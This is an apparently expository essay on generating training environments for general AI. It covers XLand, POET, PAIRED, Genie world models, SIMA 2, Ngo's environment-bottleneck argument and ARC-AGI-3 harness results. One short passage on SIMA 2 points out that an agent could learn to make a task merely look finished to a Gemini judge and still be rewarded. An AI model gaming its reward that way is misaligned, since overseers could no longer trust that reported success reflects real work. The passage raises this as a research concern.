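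An average score can hide failures. An agent that scores 1 on 90 of 100 tasks and 0 on the other ten averages 0.90, the same as an agent that scores 0.90 on every task. Stooke and colleagues sort an agent's normalised scores from lowest to highest and record the score at each percentile from 0 to 50. In this example, the 5th percentile is 0 for the first agent and 0.90 for the second. One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at all 51 percentiles and better at one or more. Because the percentiles stop at the median, an agent gets no credit for expertise in less than half of the games.

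The best possible score is unknown for most XLand games, so the researchers normalised each agent's score against the score that the best mixture of already trained agents could secure. A normalised score of 100 per cent therefore means that an agent matches earlier agents, whose play may be far from perfect. The measure does not compare agents with people.

### Filters, populations and generations

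Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn from. Before training on a task, XLand's agent plays it ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random. With thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give as examples, the task must pass three tests:

1. The agent never scores more than 450 points, so the task is not too easy.
2. The agent beats the control policy by more than 2 points in all ten episodes, so the task is not too hard.
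3. The control policy averages fewer than 5 points, so success takes more than luck.

An agent would train on this task if it scored 300 every time and the control policy scored nothing. It would stop training on the task once it sometimes scored 500.

The right thresholds for the task filter change as agents improve, so the team adjusted them with population-based training, the method that had evolved the rewards in Capture the Flag. Every 100 million steps, the training program checks whether one agent does at least as well as another at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and is more than 1 per cent better overall. If so, the weaker agent copies the stronger one with small random changes, as in Capture the Flag, but here it also takes over the stronger one's training tasks.

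The researchers trained five populations in succession, which they called generations. From the second generation on, the new agents learned partly by distillation, which means training one network to imitate another. For the first 4 billion steps, the training penalised differences from the best agent of the previous generation:

$$\ell_t = (1-r_{t-1})\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{\text{teacher}}_t \,\|\, \pi_t\big)$$

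The KL term measures how far the new agent's action probabilities are from its teacher's. The factor in front switches the penalty off after a step that earned a reward, because the researchers wanted the teacher to help the new agent find rewards without the agent becoming a copy of it. Each teacher also joined the pool of co-players, which started with one policy that stood still and another that acted at random.

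In the first two generations, an agent earned a point for satisfying its goal, then another for undoing it, and so on. Under the normal reward, an agent that moves an object may lose points without knowing it, which discourages it from touching anything. Rewarding both changes made the agents explore much more.

As the agents improved, the filter selected stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with fewer options, although nobody had programmed it to do so. The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. The last generation alone ran for at least 120 billion steps, or about 500 years of play at normal speed.

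### Scoring some reward and playing well

The test set combined each of 1,678 world-game pairs with each of seven co-players, making 11,746 tasks. None of its worlds or games appeared in training, not even in versions with different colours.

| Result on the test set | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
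| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

The researchers examined the tasks on which the final agent scored zero and judged all of them impossible for a person. Nearly all required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In one, a physics bug had put the object out of reach. The researchers therefore claim that the agent scored on every test task that a person could solve.

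The standard is modest, because a single rewarded step out of 900 is enough to meet it. The second-generation agent had already come close to meeting it while playing badly on many tasks, and later agents improved mostly in how well they played. One hand-made task rewards an agent for keeping a sphere off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly picked up the sphere and dropped it, scoring while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, often trapping it against a wall so that the agent scored for the rest of the episode.

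The team wrote 42 such tasks, many of them unlike anything the generator was likely to produce. The final agent averaged 585 points, which is at least 65 per cent of the best possible score, but it scored nothing on six tasks. In one of these, it had to lead a co-player to a particular floor. The co-player was programmed to follow the agent, but the agent did not experiment enough to discover this.

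Several of the hand-made tasks were familiar games, which the agent played zero-shot, without any training on them. In Capture the Flag, with cubes as flags, it usually found its way home with the opponent's cube, whereas the previous generation of agents often got lost. In hide-and-seek, it moved away from the seeker when hiding, often to the far side of a raised platform, and followed close behind the hider when seeking. This resembles the running and chasing in the first stage of OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment.

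Stooke and colleagues also matched 13 versions of the agent against one another, each saved at a different point in the last generation. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking. Sometimes hiding improved faster and sometimes seeking did, although these versions had never trained against each other. In a variant of Chicken, a social dilemma in which each player can share or try to dominate, later versions cooperated more with copies of themselves but tended to dominate much earlier versions.

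### What the training needed

The researchers tested each part of the method by removing it. In a run resembling the first generation, agents trained with the full method scored on 84 per cent of tasks after 16 billion training steps. Without the filter and the exploration reward, they learned nothing useful.

For a later generation, the researchers compared the 10th percentile of the agents' scores. It fell by about 20 per cent when they replaced population-based training with a range of fixed settings, and by another 30 per cent or so when they simplified the network. The original network estimated how many points each option in its goal would bring and switched its attention to the best one. Training without the task filter lowered the 10th percentile the most, by about 65 per cent.

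These results weaken the claim that standard algorithms with enough computing power suffice, because Stooke and colleagues found that pure reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks did not succeed. Competition between agents still made tasks harder, but most of the variety came from the task generator, and a hand-designed filter selected which of its tasks to use for training.

### How general the agents were

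The XLand agent was more general than AlphaZero or OpenAI Five, since a single network could play thousands of games it had never encountered. But all of those games had the same physics, the same controls for moving, looking, grabbing and using a gadget, and the same goal language. That language could describe only the present state, so nobody could ask the agent to touch the blue floor and then the red floor. The test tasks were new combinations of familiar parts. Even hide-and-seek was partly familiar, because agents had trained on games where their own goal was to see the other player.

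The agent did worse when a task broke a pattern in its training worlds. For example, those worlds never contained a place a player could not escape. When the researchers put a chasm between the agent and its target, the agent fell in and stayed there.

Some of the agent's behaviour suited unfamiliar situations. In one test, its target was on a higher floor with no ramp. It threw objects until a slab happened to land against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say that it may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may just have learned to move objects around when it did not know what to do. Chance clearly helped, and the agent earned no reward on another task that involved using objects to reach a higher floor.

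Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence of transfer. On selected hand-made tasks, the agent averaged 39 per cent of the maximum 900 points without practice, and 77 per cent after about 30 minutes (100 million steps) of fine-tuning on each task. A new network trained for as long averaged 9 per cent and never scored on most of the tasks. The agent also learned to lead the co-player that followed it. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had gained little in comparable tests, and the XLand results support OpenAI's guess that such agents need to use their skills in more contexts.

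They do not show that the skills would carry over to another simulator. SIMA 2, a later DeepMind agent, acts in several virtual worlds. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, New York University professor Julian Togelius called the result interesting because earlier attempts to train systems to play multiple games had not succeeded.

Those 30 minutes of fine-tuning amount to about five months of play at normal speed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) presented a successor, AdA, that adapts within minutes of play. The new version of XLand allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks and adds rules that transform objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. AdA gets several attempts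 at each task and remembers the earlier ones, but its parameters stay fixed during the test. One agent trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks, and another, trained for two-player tasks as well, had 533 million parameters. On 30 hand-made tasks, AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players, some of whom had a lagging connection. Enlarging the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion raised scores on new tasks, especially for larger networks, which supports the claim that richer worlds produce more general skills, at least within XLand. But people could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object to move another, which AdA had hardly ever encountered in training.

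## Algorithms and models that generate environments

People designed the objects, rules and goal language from which a program assembled AdA's tasks. *AI-GAs* (2019), by Jeff Clune of Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, had proposed automating that design work too, two years before XLand.

### Clune's three pillars

Most researchers, in Clune's account, follow a manual path to general AI. They invent building blocks such as memory, attention and planning, and somebody will eventually have to combine dozens or hundreds of them into one machine. He proposes instead an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much of the design as possible. It rests on three pillars:

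1. Search automatically for good neural network architectures.
2. Learn the learning algorithms themselves, which researchers call meta-learning. AdA, for example, had learned in training how to improve from one attempt to the next.
3. Generate the environments in which agents learn, including their rewards and the order in which agents meet them.

Clune argues for this approach partly because learned systems have outperformed hand-designed ones before. In computer vision, for example, researchers spent decades hand-coding detectors for edges and textures, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features did better. He also argues that evolution, an unintelligent process, has already produced human minds. This shows only that such a process can work. As Clune acknowledges, evolution needed an unfathomable amount of computation, and nobody knows how much of it a shortcut could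 save. He thinks this approach is more likely than manual design to produce general AI first, but he is highly uncertain.

Clune considered the third pillar the hardest and least studied. He argued that self-play does not supply it, because self-play changes the opponents but not the rest of the environment.

A program that designs environments needs a measure of success, and general intelligence is a poor one even if somebody could define it. If a breeder tried to evolve intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that did best on IQ tests, every bacterium would score zero, and the breeder would have no basis for choosing among them. Rewarding higher scores can also lead the search away from the goal. Microwave ovens came out of radar research, and rewarding engineers for heating food ever faster would not have led to them. The program therefore needs a more immediate sign that an environment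 is worth training on.

### POET

One such sign is that an environment is neither trivial nor impossible for current agents. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), which Clune co-wrote, applied this to a simulated two-legged walker seen from the side. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A terrain counts as solved if the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

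A short list of numbers describes each terrain, such as the range of gap widths, the height of stumps and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained agent, then repeats four operations, the first and last of them only at intervals:

1. It picks terrains whose own agents already score at least 200 and changes some of their numbers by a small step, which gives up to 512 candidates.
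2. It tests an existing agent on each candidate and rejects the terrain if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it gives priority to terrains unlike those it has already produced. When the collection is full, the oldest terrains drop out.
3. It trains each agent on its own terrain. The training method tries 512 random variations of the agent's parameters and moves the parameters towards the variations that scored well.
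4. It tries out the agents from all the other terrains on each terrain. If one of them does better than the resident agent, a copy takes the resident's place.

The last operation, transfer, proved essential. In one run, the agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. A copy of it started on a new terrain with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved this upright agent back to the flat ground, where it replaced the shuffling one. It later scored 349, compared with 309 for the old gait after the same amount of training. The shuffling agent did not improve substantially when trained for another 3,000 iterations without transfer. With transfer off from the start, POET solved no terrain in the hardest of three classes.

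Three full runs of POET kept 20 terrains active at a time and took about ten days each on 256 processor cores. The researchers then trained new agents from scratch on three hard terrains that POET had created and solved. These agents learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling, so their best scores in five attempts were only 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. A conventional curriculum with the same computing budget, which moved from flat ground towards the target terrain in small steps, often solved the easiest class of terrain but fell well short on the other two.

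These comparisons favour POET, since the researchers chose the targets from among the terrains it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target set in advance. The experiment does show that temporarily working on a different problem can help a stuck agent start improving again, and that nobody has to know beforehand which problem will help. But each agent POET produces is specialised for its own terrain, and mutation can only vary the few kinds of obstacle that people listed. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, conceded that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

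### Choosing levels by regret

People had to choose POET's limits of 50 and 300 points, which suit one walker and one scoring rule. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced fixed limits with a second agent. In unsupervised environment design, as they define it, a developer leaves some features of an environment open, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm sets them to suit the learner's current policy.

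Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. In a grid world it works like this:

1. An adversary builds a level by placing the agent, the goal and then the blocks, one at a time.
2. The learner and a second agent each play the level several times.
3. The program estimates the learner's regret, which is how much better it could have done.
4. Training rewards the adversary and the second agent for high regret and the learner for low regret.

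If $\theta$ is the level, $\pi^A$ the second agent's policy, $\pi^P$ the learner's, and $U^\theta$ the return on that level, then

$$\text{regret}^\theta = U^\theta(\pi^A) - U^\theta(\pi^P)$$

Suppose that reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, less for a slower route, and that the adversary can build three levels:

| Level | Second agent | Learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room with the goal in view | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
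| Goal sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal round a corner | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An adversary rewarded just for making the learner fail would always build the sealed room, which would teach the learner nothing. Regret, the gap between the second agent's score and the learner's, is zero in that room because both agents fail, and zero in the open room because both succeed. It is positive only in the room with the corner, where the second agent does better than the learner.

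If the adversary can also build a long maze in which the second agent scores 0.5 and the learner scores 0, regret in the maze is 0.5. The corner still gives the adversary a higher reward, although the learner does worse in the maze. A bonus for speed therefore encourages the adversary to build the easiest level that the learner cannot yet handle. Once the learner also scores 0.8 at the corner, regret there falls to zero and the maze becomes the most rewarding level to build, which gives the learner a curriculum.

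Strictly defined, regret compares the learner with the best possible policy, but PAIRED compares it with another agent that is still learning. The adversary, which designs the mazes, therefore gets no reward for a solvable maze that neither agent can solve, just as it gets none for an unsolvable one. Dennis and colleagues prove that if all three networks are in equilibrium, and the adversary and the second agent are jointly doing the best they can against the learner, the learner's policy minimises its worst-case regret. They also note that training several agents together may never reach that state.

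The learners were tested zero-shot on layouts designed by a person, with ten trials for each of five training runs. On simple layouts, learners trained by other methods also did well. On a difficult layout called Labyrinth, PAIRED learners reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for learners whose adversary only minimised their score and none for those trained on random levels. On another layout, Maze, the figures were 18, 0 and 0 per cent. PAIRED clearly chose better training levels, but its learners still failed most trials on both layouts, even though these were made of the same blocks as the training levels. Like XLand's task filter, regret is a good way to select from a space of environments, but it does not enlarge that space.

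### What would count as open-ended

To say whether such a system could go on forever, researchers need a definition they can test. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, start from an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of things, such as terrains, policies or scientific papers. After seeing the first $t$ of them, the observer predicts item $T$ and makes an error $\ell(t,T)$. The sequence is novel if

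$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

which means that something harder to predict always lies further ahead. It is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

which means that seeing more of the sequence always helps to predict what comes later. A system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable.

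Random noise on a television screen fails the test because the observer gradually learns how often each shade appears, after which distant future frames are no harder to predict than the next one. Repeatedly switching to unrelated channels of noise surprises the observer each time, but the sequence is not learnable because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

AlphaGo's successive policies meet the test for open-endedness when the observer is a strong human player. They contain moves that professionals would rarely make, and people who study those moves play better against the program. An observer who knew perfect play would find nothing new in them, while an average player would eventually be unable to learn from them. Meeting the test does not show that a system is broad, since AlphaGo plays only Go. It also does not show that a system has explored its whole problem,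 and Hughes and colleagues cite the simple attacks on superhuman Go programs as an example.

Scientific research also qualifies as open-ended. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier work makes the later work easier to follow. Unlike Go, research is not confined to a fixed domain.

AdA and POET, the two systems in which a program varied the environment, count as open-ended only for a while. AdA's novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, and POET will stop producing anything new once its agents can solve every terrain that its list of numbers can describe. A language model trained on a fixed data set isn't open-ended to any observer who can model that data. Hughes and colleagues concede that their condition for learnability is rather strict, since a single extra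 observation that didn't help would violate it, and they suggest a version that allows occasional exceptions.

### Language models as designers

Hughes and colleagues propose combining open-ended algorithms, which keep producing new things but only in a narrow world, with models trained on human text, which cover a great many subjects but do not keep producing new things. Such a model can also predict, to some extent, what people would find interesting, which POET and PAIRED cannot do. POET, for example, counts a gap slightly wider than the last one as a new terrain, though few people would find it interesting.

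Hughes and colleagues list several early examples. In Voyager, a language model proposes tasks for an agent in the video game Minecraft and saves successful skills in a library for reuse. OMNI uses a language model to pick interesting tasks. Eureka evolves reward functions written as code. A 2022 proposal by Jiang and others would generate programs that describe whole environments, selected for how much an agent could learn from them, how varied they are and how well they relate to reality. The same approach now extends to office and coding tasks for language-model agents.

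Environments written as code are not limited to a fixed list of obstacles, because a program can describe any rule that someone could write down. But Hughes and colleagues found that each success in evolving code was confined to a specific domain, and they called scaling up the approach to a more general setting an open problem.

### Worlds generated frame by frame

A world model is a network that simulates an environment without written rules. It learns from recordings to predict what an observer will see next, given what has happened so far and the latest action. DeepMind's Genie models use such predictions to generate playable worlds. Genie 2, which Google DeepMind (2024) presented as a source of unlimited training environments, produces a three-dimensional world from a single image. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes its successor, which generates a world from a written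 description and runs in real time at 24 frames a second and a resolution of 720p.

The model stores no map, so if a player walks away from a house and returns, the model has to reconstruct the house from frames it generated earlier, and small errors build up. Genie 3's visual memory goes back about a minute, and its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes.

DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It adds sound, spoken dialogue and more natural human movement, and users can change the weather or introduce a character by typing while the world is running. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans*, scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. This implies one minute for Genie 3, which fits the length of its memory better than the several minutes of consistency DeepMind had claimed. According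 to News.at's *Genie 4*, DeepMind published no resolution, frame rate or maximum session length, and acknowledged that objects can change appearance in longer sessions. Runway, a video-generation company, had released a comparable system, GWM Worlds 2, some months earlier.

An XLand episode also lasted two minutes, so worlds of this length could hold simple tasks, but not a 45-minute game of Dota. Accuracy may be the greater difficulty. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* points out that an agent trained on wrong physics may become good at problems that exist only in the simulation. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had found several faults in a hand-written simulator, where programmers could look for the faulty rule, whereas a learned world has no such rule to correct.

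Parker-Holder and Fruchter also list interactions between several independent agents in a shared world as an unsolved research problem for Genie 3, a limitation that matters for autocurricula. Genie 4's more convincing people do not solve this problem, because one model generates them along with the scenery, and they are not separate agents that learn from their own rewards. For now, these models can provide a single learner with endless scenery, but not with the competing learners that made hide-and-seek progressively harder.

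### SIMA 2

A Genie world also has no score, because the model only predicts what an action will look like and has no information about the agent's goal. Agents trained in such worlds must get their tasks and rewards from elsewhere. The SIMA agents are DeepMind's main attempt to provide them. The first SIMA followed hundreds of short instructions, such as going to a campfire, in several commercial video games. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes its successor, which is built on Gemini, Google's language and vision model, and can plan several steps ahead and discuss what it is doing.

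SIMA 2 receives the same image as a human player and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind built it by further training a small Gemini model on a mixture of gameplay and ordinary Gemini data. Most of the training data is recordings of people playing games, paired with instructions. This training is much closer to AlphaStar's first stage than to learning everything from competition.

The strongest evidence of SIMA 2's generality comes from two games that DeepMind kept out of this training. In Minecraft, the team used 50 tasks in fighting, mining and crafting, each with 15 starting conditions. Gemini's training data included a great deal about Minecraft, so these tasks mainly test whether the agent can act on that knowledge. ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, first became available in June 2024, so it better tests how the agent handles unfamiliar surroundings, although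 it too involves gathering, crafting and fighting. The SIMA Team report that SIMA 2 "substantially closes the gap with human performance" across their range of games.

SIMA 2 also practised without human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores the attempt, which provides data for further training. The SIMA Team say that the agent learned new skills in unfamiliar games this way, and they also showed it improving in worlds generated by Genie 3. With Genie added, the loop generates the world, the task and the reward, which covers most of Clune's third pillar.

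SIMA 2's training in Genie 3's worlds is so far only a demonstration. DeepMind measured the agent's performance in ASKA and Minecraft but judged it only qualitatively in Genie 3's worlds, so nobody yet knows how much an agent gains from training there. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* likewise describes training SIMA in Genie 4 as a possibility raised by DeepMind. The training loop also depends on Gemini to recognise success from the picture, so an agent that learned to make a task look finished would receive the same reward as one that had finished it.

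## Why environment design came to be seen as the bottleneck

Programs that build worlds ease the "problem problem", the shortage of interesting environments. But a large supply helps little if hardly any of them lead to general intelligence. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo thought this could well be the case. He believed that people forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI) paid too little attention to what the systems would train on.

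### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo supposes that researchers already have a training algorithm and a network that would be generally intelligent if its parameters had the right values. Training measures the network's loss, a number for how badly it does on its tasks, and adjusts the parameters to lower it. If the possible parameter values are pictured as a landscape whose height is the loss, training is a walk downhill.

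For any environment, he then asks how much better generally intelligent parameter settings perform than the rest, and whether training leads to them. The easy paths hypothesis is that in many environments, general intelligence does far better than narrow skill and training can reach it easily. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among complicated ones that contain many tasks.

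An environment can reward general intelligence without ever producing it. Suppose a cleaning robot trains in fifty simulated flats. A robot that could explore and map any flat would do well in all fifty. But memorising the way to the dock in one more flat lowers the loss immediately, while a partly developed ability to make maps may not lower it at all. Training could therefore produce a robot that has only memorised fifty routes.

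The argument assumes that future training will adjust networks gradually, as today's does, because a perfect optimiser would find the lowest point of the loss landscape however hilly it was. Ngo also assumes that designers will build little knowledge into the network, so what it learns will depend mainly on its environment. He counts a data set as an environment, so predicting text is one environment among others.

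### What chess, Go and StarCraft produced

Ngo's first premise comes from the history of AI. Researchers have repeatedly picked a task that seemed to require general intelligence, then found that a program could master it without any. They built programs for chess, Go and StarCraft that were each good at one game. Ngo argues that anyone who now believes they have found tasks that require general intelligence should explain why they are in a better position than the people who once believed this about chess.

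A commenter on the post objected that a lack of environments wasn't holding the field back. The difficulty in mastering Go had never been writing a program that implemented the rules. Agents still did badly on Atari games that researchers had been using for years, and OpenAI had not used all the text it had collected for GPT-3, the large language model it had presented a few weeks earlier. On this view, researchers had plenty of unsolved problems and too little computing power to solve them.

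Ngo granted that his claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the coming decades. But he replied that solving an unsolved game might not bring general AI any closer. He asked people to imagine having algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power. If they would not know what to train on, he argued, environments will become the bottleneck unless somebody works on them in the meantime.

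His reply is sound, and the Dota 2 project illustrates it. More computing power made OpenAI Five better at Dota 2, but it still couldn't do anything else.

### Training rewards only the tasks it contains

The second premise explains why this keeps happening. The loss is always measured on a specific task, so training has no principled way to favour a network whose solution would also work on other tasks. Researchers can add more tasks, as DeepMind did in XLand a year later, but Ngo doubts they can come close to covering the full range a generally intelligent system would have to handle. They can also use regularisation, techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data. He expects this to help, but nobody knew whether it could produce anything like the human ability to do mathematics, which people never evolved to do.

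GPT-3 fit this premise least well, because OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could attempt a wide variety of tasks. Another commenter argued that GPT-3 had already learned many human-like concepts from text and that its weakness was its architecture. On this view, a better architecture trained on the same text might learn to reason.

Ngo answered that what a network learns comes from its environment. He compared GPT-3, which was fluent but arguably couldn't reason, with the chess computer Deep Blue, though he considered GPT-3 much weaker evidence for his view. He thought it plausible that training on text alone would level off before producing reasoning. But he conceded that GPT-3 had moved him towards thinking the environment mattered less.

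Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, also shifted his views because of GPT-3. The hard paths hypothesis was one of the main reasons he expected general AI later than others working on deep learning did. GPT-3 showed "quite a lot of generality", so he gave more weight to the possibility that designing the environment would not be very hard, and he shortened his timelines.

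### Whether human evolution shows that the path is easy

Clune's point that unguided evolution produced human minds seems to favour easy paths. Ngo's third premise is that human evolution is weak evidence for this, because anyone able to ask the question must live where intelligence arose.

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not show how hard it is to evolve, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it happened. This would be true in a galaxy where intelligence evolved on half of a million living planets, and equally true in one where it evolved on a single planet. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) had raised this objection to the argument that engineers could soon match what blind evolution had done.

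The objection is weaker on one theory of how to reason about such cases, which treats a person's own existence as evidence for the galaxy with more observers. Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence in convergent evolution, where separate lineages arrive at the same trait. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved intelligence separately, and people could have existed without clever octopuses. That suggests that this much intelligence is fairly easy to evolve. But the step from there to human intelligence may still be hard, and these animals all inherited the beginnings of a nervous system from a common ancestor that may have been unusually promising.

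Ngo thinks our ancestors' lives had many features that would be difficult to recreate. He accepts that the human example would be strong evidence if they hadn't. He lists the calories in cooked meat, dexterous fingers, a versatile voice and sharp senses, along with several features of social life. Our ancestors lived in large groups, had to coordinate when hunting, competed for mates who might be unfaithful, and had long childhoods with close ties to their parents. They also benefited from teaching and from noticing when somebody broke a norm. If general intelligence arose only because all of these came together, an environment that produces it will be difficult to design.

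Much of this list is social, which is somewhat encouraging for researchers who train many agents together. Ngo includes multi-agent autocurricula among the features that might be necessary.

### Animals with human-sized brains

Ngo also imagines giving various animal species as many neurons as humans have, while keeping their brains at their present size and weight and letting them run without energy. Their bodies can't change, but the structure and contents of their brains can keep evolving for about a hundred million years without any contact with humans. If easy paths are common, many of these species should end up able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws.

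He expects almost all of them to gain new narrow abilities and most to stop there. Many animals are too solitary to benefit much from communication. Even social species may have little use for language, since none has developed a rudimentary one. Others can't handle complex tools, or would soon be so good at exploiting other animals that they would gain nothing from further intelligence.

Nobody can run this experiment, so it mostly makes Ngo's intuition explicit. It also does not fully avoid the problem of observers, as he acknowledges. Chimpanzees share most of our history, so their result would be weak evidence about other environments. Distant relatives might share some ancient feature that happened to be essential, such as sexual selection or DNA's limited capacity, which could leave too little room to store a separate trick for every situation.

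The commenter who had defended GPT-3 pointed out that language is hard for animals to evolve, because it is useful only to a creature whose companions already use it, but that designers can give it to machines ready-made. Ngo agreed and edited his post, but he doubted that designers could supply everything else as easily. Even the best video games were far from simulating objects that an agent could handle as flexibly as real ones, and a system that invents scientific theories might need thousands or millions of examples to learn from. He remained very uncertain about the hypotheses, but thought hard paths plausible enough to make him expect general AI later than he otherwise would.

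### Unfamiliar games as a test

Six years later, models first trained on text can play games that their makers did not train them on. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol completing a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. XLand's test games were also unfamiliar, but each came with a description of the goal.

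ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark designed to remove that kind of help. Its games take place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player has at most seven kinds of action. The instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and should win, but not how the game works or what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

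The scoring measures how quickly a player works out what to do. If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above the human standard. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels, which combine what the player has learned in earlier ones, count for more.

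The designers say that humans can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester would score only 48 per cent on the public games.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the games used to test commercial models, 0.50 per cent. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. Both were on the same games, but with different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game.

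ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it wrote in its replies. OpenAI complained in July that this discarded the private reasoning behind each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

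The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, gives Astra these two forms of memory. They affected its score more than how much it reasoned before each move. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best result on the standard harness.

Both figures are valid. The 62.7 per cent is right for comparing models, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares it with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions. The higher figure is at least as relevant for judging whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game, since the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, similarly rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, according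 to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

His distinction matters because a tailored harness can hide how little a model generalises. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and zero on another when it used a harness that Duke University researchers had developed on a few of the public games. Astra's result was much more even. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels.

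### What the scores do to each hypothesis

Astra's results are strong evidence against the most pessimistic version of the hard paths hypothesis, which says that any environment people could realistically build would produce only narrow skills. They give much less support to the easy paths hypothesis, which says that *many* environments would work. Text is only one environment, and a very unusual one because generally intelligent people wrote it, while training on chess, Go or StarCraft still seems to produce only narrow skills. Text also supplies concepts and methods that an agent in a simulated world would have to discover, so the success of training on it mainly supports the objection that designers can provide language ready-made.

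The forecast that Ngo drew from his hypothesis has weakened the most. Good environments may be rare, but their rarity won't delay general AI if researchers have already found one.

Ngo's doubts about text alone have held up better. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models without extra reasoning steps still did poorly in 2026 on the first ARC benchmark, a set of puzzles from 2019. Models that reason before answering did well, but mostly in fields where they had enough background knowledge and where their answers could be checked exactly during training. According to the paper, this suggests that their reasoning remains tied to the tasks they train on, much as Ngo's second premise would predict. Astra, which came out after the paper, has made that conclusion harder to defend.

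Preparation for this type of game could explain part of the improvement. The private games have different rules from the public ones, but a company could generate many similar puzzles and train on them. Claude Opus 5, whose developers could have known the format, had raised the record to 30.2 per cent in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The creator of Witness thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

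That result concerns Opus 5, but Astra's record is also uneven. According to TNW, Astra scored no higher than the model it replaced on a broad index of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most situations people face.

The result is disappointing in an unexpected way for the bet on competing agents, because the systems that have come closest to mastering unfamiliar games started from human writing, not from competition in simulated worlds. The scores don't show how much of Astra's ability came from text and how much from later training, so learning in environments may have contributed something essential. They also don't show that competition in a richer world would have failed.

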